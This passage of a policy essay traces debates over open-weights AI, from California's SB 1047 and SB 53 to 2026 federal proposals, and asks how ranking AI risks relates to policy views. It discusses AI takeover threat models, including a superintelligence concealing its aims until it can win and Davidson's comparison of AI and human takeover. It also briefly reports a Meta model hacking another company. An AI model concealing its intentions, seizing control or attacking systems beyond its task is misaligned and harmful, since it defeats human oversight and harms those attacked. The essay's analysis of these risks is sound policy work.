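As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) treated any modified copy of Alder's model as a derivative, however much work someone else had put into it. Alder could avoid most duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, including any that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model.

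If Alder could not rule these out, its protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" against them. Before release, Alder also needed reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the model or a derivative to cause critical harm. Unlike a closed developer, Alder could not close Birch's account. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the trade group Chamber of Progress, quotes policy researcher Jon Askonas as saying that open developers would assume "indefinite liability" for hostile retraining.

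The shutdown rule added to the worry because it covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the custody or control of "a person", without making clear that this person was the developer. If it meant anyone, the developer would have needed a way to stop a copy or derivative running on someone else's computer.

The amendments limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. They also shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, which made Cedar responsible for its own model. A duty to take reasonable care replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard. If Birch's version caused $600 million of damage to a power grid, the attorney general would have to show that Alder had been careless. The penalty for a first violation could not exceed $15 million, though a court could add damages.

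Birch's case was still not entirely clear, because the bill's final definition of a derivative refers to fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million but stays below the computing threshold. Read literally, that leaves out a $7,500 job. Alder might have been responsible anyway, because its testing had to consider later modifications. It could not have used its license to pass the liability to Birch, because the bill voided such terms.

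### Would the bill have restricted open weights?

The final bill allowed open weights but could have stopped a developer from publishing a sufficiently dangerous model. If Alder knew that anyone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, it could not have relied on them to make the release safe. It would have needed good evidence that the model lacked the dangerous abilities, or that other defenses would prevent a catastrophe. A closed developer with an equally capable model could also have cited its monitoring and its ability to refuse requests. The bill would therefore have restricted open models more as models became more capable, even though it held both kinds of developer to the same standard.

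SB 1047 would not have covered the best-known open models of the period. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used about 38% of the number of operations required for coverage, and DeepSeek-R1 used about 4%. Almost nobody who adapted an open model would have spent the $10 million on computing needed to become a covered developer, so universities and small companies could have kept fine-tuning models without taking on that status.

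Falling prices would have exempted some models from the bill. At Alder's price, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost $75 million and would not be covered. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but the cost thresholds could rise only with inflation.

Earlier versions of SB 1047 covered more models. After its April amendments, the bill also applied to any model trained with enough computing power to perform about as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could reach that level in 2026 with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The early text could therefore have eventually covered fairly small developers, while the final text would have missed cheap models with the same abilities. The change made the bill less threatening to people who feared concentrated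 power, but less useful to people who feared misaligned AI.

### Fear of powerful companies on both sides

The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The first two mostly argued for it by citing catastrophic risks. In the sponsors' joint statement after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that catastrophic threats might arise quickly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, cited biological weapons and a power grid failure as examples.

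The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, works on economic power. When the Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, the group's director, Teri Olle, said AI should serve the public and not just "a few powerful tech companies". Economic Security California Action (2024) particularly welcomed CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that could not afford their own. In a later press release from the California State Senate, Olle said it was time to hold the largest technology companies accountable for their "unchecked power".

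Mozilla feared the same companies and opposed the bill. Its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) compared AI to the early internet and warned that the bill would further concentrate the industry in a few large firms. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI, agreed in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He expected that if the creators of general-purpose models were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create them. He also argued that concentrating control in a few companies creates single points of failure.

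Supporters replied that the bill applied only to the biggest developers. House Science Committee Democrats still warned that the few regulated firms could influence the rules to protect their own power. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* makes a similar objection to the Frontier Model Division, a state office in earlier versions of the bill, because its small board would have been an obvious target for lobbyists.

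Olle and Mozilla disagreed about whether regulation would restrain large companies or protect them. The final thresholds support Olle's view on small developers, because a company that spent $5 million on a model had no new duties as a developer. Mozilla's argument is stronger for a future open frontier model, since a closed competitor could comply more easily. But in 2024 an organization that could spend $100 million on training was likely to be a large company itself, such as Meta.

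The amendments also removed or weakened provisions that addressed economic power directly. The introduced bill required developers who sold access to covered models to publish their prices, and it banned anticompetitive behavior in setting prices or access. The final bill dropped both rules. The introduced bill also required a state department to have CalCompute created, while the final bill called only for a plan. Both versions of the CalCompute provision depended on funding from the legislature.

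### Objections about cost and legal uncertainty

Many opponents had reasons unrelated to who held power. In Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, industry groups called the harms "theoretical" and objected to compliance costs and uncertainty about which models the bill covered. Howard also feared that talented researchers would leave California. Bengio and his co-signatories thought large companies were unlikely to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests.

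In a letter to Wiener on 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) mainly criticized the bill's duties as vague and impractical. They said an open model's developer can't control its users, just as a word processor's developer can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance" and for limits on the Frontier Model Division's discretion over which models to regulate. They also praised CalCompute.

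Later that month, the legislature passed the bill without the phrase or the division. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that amendments gave oversight and enforcement to the attorney general instead. Mozilla acknowledged improvements but still objected that a new Board of Frontier Models would oversee the computing thresholds without being required to relax them as AI proved safe. The governor would have appointed one of the board's nine members from the open-source community.

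Howard first objected that the bill's definition of a covered model was too broad. In June, he argued in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047 was actually meant for systems, not models* that the bill had borrowed a definition meant for complete AI systems and therefore covered no models at all. Better wording might have resolved both objections without changing anyone's view of concentrated power.

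### Qualified supporters

Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Anthropic sells closed models, so it would not have been responsible for altered copies of published weights.

The sponsors reported that Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had praised the bill. The sponsors did not give either man's reasons, so the praise is poor evidence of which risk each ranked first.

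The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who signed the letter with Bengio, is a clearer example of someone who didn't take the expected side. He founded Creative Commons, which argued for lighter duties on open developers in Europe, yet he considered SB 1047 the bare minimum for effective regulation.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message begins by praising California's AI industry, which includes 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). His main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so (The Hill).

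Newsom also thought the bill was too strict in some ways. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he complained that it would apply tough standards to a large system's most basic functions without considering whether people used the system in high-risk settings. Howard had likewise wanted legislators to regulate risky uses rather than the development of models. Newsom's main objection might suggest a law that covered smaller models, but such a law could have burdened many more open developers than SB 1047.

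These reasons did not include open weights or concentrated power. Newsom did not rule out a state law, but he said it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", Legal Dive reported. He asked a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to analyze the risks of leading models.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, forbid the release of a risky model or make a developer responsible for what others do to published weights. Its security provisions concern unreleased weights. Under SB 53, Alder could publish its model if it disclosed its safety practices and followed them.

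The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed changes that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers also no longer had to publish risk assessments for models that only their own staff could use. They would instead give the state a confidential summary, which would inform officials about these models but not the public.

New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have blocked some open releases. The final law relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports, and does not ban open weights or require a shutdown capability.

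Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, together with the Secure AI Project. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, urged Newsom to sign the bill and praised its protection for employees who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which had a qualified view of SB 1047, supported SB 53, while parts of the technology industry remained opposed.

It is harder to tell whether defenders of open models changed their minds. SB 53 left out the duties that had troubled them most, so someone could accept it and still oppose SB 1047 for the same reasons as before. The sponsors got a law passed by dropping the rules that might have kept a dangerous model's weights private.

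## Who took which side when Washington considered restricting open weights in 2026?

California and New York eventually passed laws that let developers publish their weights. The question of whether to restrict open weights came up again in Washington in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open model Kimi K3. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the White House accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's closed model Fable to build Kimi K3, a technique called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions, and some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

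These officials were mainly worried about China. Someone who feared misaligned AI would want limits on any sufficiently capable open model, wherever it came from. A ban on Chinese models would not have restricted American open models or stopped people in other countries from downloading Kimi K3.

American companies had reason to take the reports seriously because, on 12 June, the government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

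### What the July letter argued

Twenty-five organizations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July (Nvidia and others, 2026). The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Mistral, two large start-up investors, and the nonprofits Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. CrowdStrike, which had found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for Tibetan customers, also signed.

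The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think closed models can be breached or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The attack on Hugging Face that month gave them a good example. Closed American tools refused to analyze the attackers' code, so Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. This shows that a defender may need a model that won't refuse. A closed developer could have met the same need if it had approved Hugging Face for special access quickly enough.

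The signatories are concerned about concentration in markets. They want the gains from AI to be "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and customers to be able to change suppliers without losing what they have built. They don't mention coups or leaders who escape democratic control, or discuss AI systems that pursue their own goals. Their case is much closer to the one CDT made in 2024 than to Forethought's.

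The letter calls on policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest public money in data and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation as a common technique but accepts targeted legal action against unlawful attempts to copy closed models.

### Who signed later, and what they stood to gain

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed the letter over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. The signatories on Microsoft's later copy of the letter include Amazon, AMD, Intel, EleutherAI and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

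Many of the signatories had money at stake. As NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out, everyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips, and Nvidia makes most of them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI "should be great for chips". Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving models away, and doing so can hurt rivals that charge for theirs. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power to people who run open models.

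It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed the letter, because they sell access to closed models that compete with open ones. Perhaps they feared that the government would restrict their models next, as it had restricted Anthropic's. Signing also required little of them, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation or Chinese open models.

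Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the company would not stop "until they kneecap open source". The investor Bill Gurley thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Anthropic did have a commercial grievance, since the White House had named its model as the one Moonshot copied.

### Amodei's reply for Anthropic

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not address either of his two main fears.

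His first fear, as in his 2025 essay on DeepSeek, is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He thinks it doesn't matter whether those models have open weights, because the most dangerous one might be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

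Amodei puts misuse and misalignment second. He accepts that open models may be riskier than closed ones in both respects, but points out that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban that applies to those businesses would not stop them.

He asks for three measures instead:

- **Chip controls:** the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
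- **Action against large-scale distillation:** Amodei thinks distillation can't put China ahead, but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier despite its shortage of chips.
- **Mandatory safety testing:** all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

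A government with permanent military superiority would be an extreme case of power concentration, so Amodei ranks a version of that danger above misaligned AI. But the chip controls he favors would leave fewer countries able to develop frontier models. They would also hurt Nvidia, which had won permission in December 2025 to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. In November, House leaders from both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

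Amodei agrees with much of the July letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control. The two sides are also closer on distillation than their public quarrel suggested, because both want targeted legal and commercial measures. But Amodei disagrees that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects it to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to manufacture and distribute even in the best case.

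The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency because, when Anthropic objected in June to the order against its own models, it argued in part that other models had the same capability. Supporters of open weights make a similar argument against banning Chinese models. But Anthropic had asked only to keep selling access to models it could monitor and switch off, so the two positions are compatible, though both are convenient for the company.

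### Would mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails the test. If the government only published the result, developers could still release the weights. If it could block the release, the test would effectively ban the most capable open models, unless developers found a way to make them safe.

As under SB 1047, an open model might fail tests that an equally capable closed model would pass, because testers would have to assume that users would remove the open model's safeguards.

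A fixed limit would also make open models fall further behind closed ones, which would worry anyone who fears exclusive access. If closed models crossed the limit in January and open models were four months behind, open developers would reach it in May. If they could publish nothing stronger while closed models kept improving, the gap would grow to 16 months by the following May.

How soon this would matter depends on which capabilities count as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and criticizes Amodei's statement for not addressing this. Amodei says testing should settle the question. He also cites modular training, which Anthropic and AE Studio have researched, as one promising way to make open models safer. If such methods worked, a capable open model could pass the tests.

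A 2025 Senate bill, summarized in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would require developers to take part in government testing and to hand over their code, data and weights on request. It would treat publishing an open-source system as deploying it, and a developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, Senate negotiators went beyond requiring participation with a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

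An American law could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological attacks because they threaten it too. Until China cooperated, mandatory testing with a power to block releases would mostly restrain American developers of open models. So although Sacks was wrong about what Anthropic had asked for, he had some reason to worry about what its proposal might lead to.

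### Scott Alexander's case for staying neutral

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, fears superintelligent AI most, yet he takes no side on open weights in his August essay. He doubts they can stay legal in the long run but doesn't want AI safety advocates to campaign against them.

Alexander's main reason is political. He thinks the public resents the burden of preparing for a disaster, then demands drastic action after the first small one. He therefore argues that advocates should push for early restrictions only where waiting for a warning would be fatal. He thinks AI takeover is such a case, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

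Criminal hacking does not meet it. It might cause billions of dollars in damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people outside government killed no one. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people would be enough to make the government ban open weights.

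Alexander concedes that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack between those two points, in which case the first warning could be a catastrophe. He thinks it is more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become more deadly, and that hacking will alarm people in any case. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a ban passed after the first attack would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

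Alexander also sees value in open weights. He fears that without them, people might depend on AI companies as serfs depended on landowners, with fewer and harder ways to stay independent. Like Bostrom, he had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. In 2016, he assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that anyone could copy and improve. He finds open models less frightening now that progress depends on huge training runs, because people can use a published model without being able to build its successor.

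### Did most safety organizations stay quiet?

Alexander wrote that most AI safety organizations had stayed neutral and that he knew of none that made open weights a main focus of its activism, though he said he might have missed some. Some had proposed policies that would rule out strong open models, but he thought they saw this as collateral damage.

His description fits 2026 fairly well. MIRI's draft agreement would ban all training above a limit, whether the model was open or closed. ControlAI's licensing proposal had no rule on publishing weights. METR and SecureBio had helped OpenAI assess the risks of an open release. None of these groups signed the July letter, although several other nonprofits did. In September, Hedlin still thought the question of what the government should do about open models had received "surprisingly little attention".

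The description fits 2023 and 2024 less well, because some safety advocates had taken a side before the industry united against restrictions. Holly Elmore called for limits on publishing weights in her protest at Meta, and MIRI and the Center for AI Policy called for them in comments to NTIA.

These organizations' silence is also weak evidence of what they believe. Alexander, for example, expects open weights to end badly and recommends being honest about that, but he thinks a campaign against them would use up all the movement's goodwill and still fail.

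### Zuckerberg on concentrated power

Mark Zuckerberg made the most direct argument based on the danger of concentrated power. In July, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the "defining question of our age" was who would have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In an essay published on 10 August, he complained that people treat "an extreme concentration of power" as the only safe path, as quoted in The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). He added that hoping for a benevolent absolute power had not worked well in the past.

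Zuckerberg warned about governments as well as companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so he is closer to Forethought's concerns than the July letter was. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also argued that American restrictions would benefit foreign developers.

Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer on the same day. It has 30 billion parameters, about 1% as many as Kimi K3, and can run on a laptop. A model like that makes people less dependent on AI companies for everyday work, but would do little against a plotter with exclusive access to a frontier system. Meta had launched its stronger model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April, but Zuckerberg now promised to publish the weights of a version of it.

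Under Zuckerberg's plan, Meta's independent board would approve safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg and Amodei therefore both accept that some models may be too dangerous to publish. Amodei wants the law to require testing for this, while Zuckerberg would leave the decision with Meta.

Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. The hack does not refute Zuckerberg's argument, but it shows that concentrated power was not the only danger at Meta.

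### The companies that wanted openness and a slower pace

On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

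The statement does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, and it doesn't mention open weights. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) also lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, as signatories.

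Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that most people signed the statement as individuals, but OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. OpenAI therefore endorsed both documents.

| Company | Open-weights letter | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed after publication | Endorsed by the company |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Endorsed by the company |
| Google | Signed after publication | Signed by some employees |
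| Meta | Original signatory | Signed by some employees |

OpenAI can publish its weaker models and still want a way to slow the development of the strongest ones without contradicting itself. But the two aims could conflict if governments ever used the tools that the statement asks for. Strong open models are only months behind, so their developers could overtake the leaders during a long slowdown that didn't cover them. Extending the slowdown to open models might make it one of the restrictions that the July letter opposed.

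### Where the White House and Congress ended up

The White House's process for testing models before release is voluntary. President Trump created it by executive order in June, and it lets frontier developers share models with the government before the public gets them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. An NDTV opinion piece says, without giving a source, that the process "reportedly" covers only the most powerful closed systems. If that is correct, the process neither tests open models before release nor restricts them. The government can still examine them in other ways, as CAISI did when it tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart.

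The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models. The Commerce Department would have to identify what prevents people from adopting them and publicly compare them with models from foreign adversaries. It would also assess those foreign models for censorship, security flaws and help with weapons. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from his office, describes no ban on Chinese models and no duty to publish American ones. It also doesn't mention an incentive like the one in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which would give companies antitrust protection in return for regular open releases.

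Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced the bill on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

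Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention open weights, but its definition of superintelligence could affect them. The definition covers any system that people could "easily" modify to match or exceed human abilities across many tasks. A developer might keep a closed model below that level by refusing to let customers retrain it, but it could not stop people from retraining the model after publishing the weights. A new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but destroying one would be almost impossible once people had downloaded it.

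The sponsors appealed to both fears. In the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", and Sanders objects to letting a few technology executives write their own rules. Their bill would let a single federal department decide which advanced systems anyone could deploy.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, can still veto legislation. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of either act would have to reintroduce it.

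## Does the risk people rank first predict the policy they support?

The risk a person ranks first only weakly predicts the policy they support. Some people depart from the expected pattern for commercial or political reasons. Others do so logically, because a ranking of risks doesn't measure how much a policy would change each risk.

### Why a ranking cannot settle the policy

As an illustration, suppose that merging all frontier developers into one project would cut the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 8% but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%. The total expected harm is the sum of each risk multiplied by how bad its outcome would be. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total rises from 13 to 14, so the merger does more harm than good. If takeover is twice as bad as dictatorship, the total falls from 23 to 22, so the merger is worthwhile.

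The merger reduces expected harm only if takeover is more than 1.5 times as bad as dictatorship. Someone who considers them equally bad would still rank takeover first, because it is more likely, but should oppose the merger.

People can also disagree about what the merger would do. The table compares three invented people.

| | Takeover risk | Dictatorship risk | Which outcome is worse? | Expected harm | Supports the merger? |
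|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% to 8% | 3% to 6% | Takeover, by a factor of two | 23 to 22 | Yes |
| Ben | 10% to 9% | 3% to 6% | Takeover, by a factor of two | 23 to 24 | No |
| Carla | 10% to 8% | 3% to 3.25% | Dictatorship, by a factor of four | 22 to 21 | Yes |

Ana and Ben rank the risks the same way and agree about how bad each outcome would be. Ben opposes the merger only because he expects a smaller safety benefit than Ana does, perhaps because the project would still race against China. Carla fears dictatorship most, but she supports the merger because she trusts the people who would supervise it.

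Real disagreements often concern effects like these. Forethought, for example, asks whether competition between companies does more good by encouraging safety than harm by encouraging them to cut corners. It is also uncertain whether frontier development will stay concentrated anyway. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expect only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expect dozens of states and other groups to be able to do so. If the majority is right, a merger of American companies might not create a lasting monopoly or prevent many dangerous attempts elsewhere.

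### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

The weights in the example depend on how bad a misaligned AI's rule would be compared with a human dictator's. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, though he calls his work a rough research note.

Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and that ordinary life still does. Developers can watch an AI system much more closely during training and try to reward only good behavior. He considers current models kinder and more honest than most people, and expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

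But seizing power would be evidence about either ruler's values. If an AI seized power, its training would have failed in some way, and its values might be very strange. Davidson replies that training might have failed to make the AI cooperative while still giving it mostly good values. A person willing to seize the world would probably be worse than average, and might be narcissistic, vengeful or sadistic. A secure ruler would have less reason to mistreat people, but one who enjoyed cruelty might do so anyway. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although the human could avoid many by following AI advice.

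He acknowledges a serious weakness in his argument. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can score, such as programming. This training rewards persistence and efficiency more than kindness, so an AI with these drives might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to people.

One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, thought that Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, and expected the new training methods to make alignment harder. Another argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because many unintended AI goals would lead to extinction and almost no competent person wants it. Even under a brutal dictator, the survivors' descendants might one day live in a better society.

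A critic of that argument replied that nobody has ever had enough power to show what a person would do with it. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a ruler with advanced AI could replace anyone he disliked with an AI companion. The first commenter doubted that AI companions would satisfy such a ruler, because most human desires, including the desire to be feared, involve other people.

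These arguments partly support the expected pattern. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard will consider AI takeover both more likely and worse, so even a small reduction in its probability may justify a merger. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy will see less benefit in a merger and may consider a human dictator worse than an AI ruler.

A few people would eventually welcome AI control of major decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that humans should deliberately give most high-stakes decisions to aligned, well-tested AI systems whose priorities can change in response to moral arguments. Someone who accepts this argument may worry less about humans losing control than about a dictator making his current values permanent.

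Even Davidson's ranking depends on the question. He told AXRP that AI takeover was probably the most important risk from AI, with coups second, but he thought extra effort to prevent coups would be more valuable because fewer people work on them. Ranking AI takeover higher need not conflict with his note, which compares takeovers of the whole world, because a coup might capture only one country.

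### What the surveys can and cannot show

No published survey appears to have tested whether people who most fear misaligned AI and people who most fear concentrated power disagree about open weights or centralization.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) came closest to answering this question. In the summer of 2024, they asked 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use made up 10.6% of the answers, alignment and control 4.0%, power concentration 3.9%, and existential risk 3.4%. Most respondents also agreed that advanced AI models should be open source, though the survey did not define "open source".

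O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how the answers to these two questions were related. But fear of concentrated power can't be the main reason these researchers support open models, because even if everyone who named that risk supported open source, they would make up fewer than one in ten of its supporters. Many of the others may want models they can study, or think scientists should share their work.

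A comparison of the two groups would also be imprecise. Of the roughly 3,700 people who answered the question about their greatest worry, only about 150 named alignment and control, and a similar number named power concentration. With groups that small, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 11 percentage points in their support for open source. About 92% of the people invited never started the survey, and those who did may have had unusual views.

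One result shows why people's fears are an unreliable guide to the policies they support. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried about alignment or existential risk, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the individuals who worried about these risks may not have been the ones who wanted speed.

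In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) used a more suitable method. They asked 76 experts how well each of 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Those risks didn't include AI takeover or dictatorship, so the results can't show how experts would trade one against the other. Researchers could test this directly with the same method by asking about those two risks instead and including a merger and a ban on open weights among the measures.

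Such a survey would need to define its terms. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats power concentration as a crucial factor in the risk of catastrophic misuse, so a respondent who chose "misuse" might be thinking of a dictator. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate their "malicious use" category with an answer that mentions armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations" as well as bad actors.

### Who breaks the pattern?

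Some people who rank misaligned AI as the top risk defend open models or don't oppose them. Scott Alexander thinks a campaign against open models would waste political goodwill, and danielms thinks frontier companies' internal systems are much more dangerous. Someone who agrees with danielms might even see open models as useful competition, since a ban would send more customers and money to the companies training the most powerful systems.

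Some people fear concentrated power but want to restrict a rival state. Dario Amodei, for example, wants to deny China advanced chips, while someone who expects an American president to become a dictator might oppose that policy. In a survey, they might both choose "concentrated power" as their main fear. To predict which policies they support, researchers would also have to ask whose power they fear.

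Another group opposes both open release of the most capable models and a single project, but this may reveal little about what its members want instead. Davidson and his colleagues want several developers that guard their weights and share access in other ways. MIRI wants nobody to train more capable models, so it would reject that alternative too. Davidson is also an exception to the expected pattern because he ranks AI takeover first in importance but tentatively opposes a merger.

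### Could other motives explain the policies better?

Fear of misuse often explains opposition to open weights better than fear of misaligned AI, as in much of the 2023 debate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, opposes publishing any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. For other models, it recommends that developers weigh the costs and benefits of each release.

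Two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite decisions if they disagree about misuse. Suppose, again for illustration, that publishing a model would raise the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 10.5% and reduce the risk of dictatorship from 3% to 2%. If the outcomes are equally bad, expected harm falls from 13 to 12.5, which favors publication. If publication would also raise the risk of an equally bad biological attack from 2% to 4%, expected harm rises from 15 to 16.5, which favors withholding the model.

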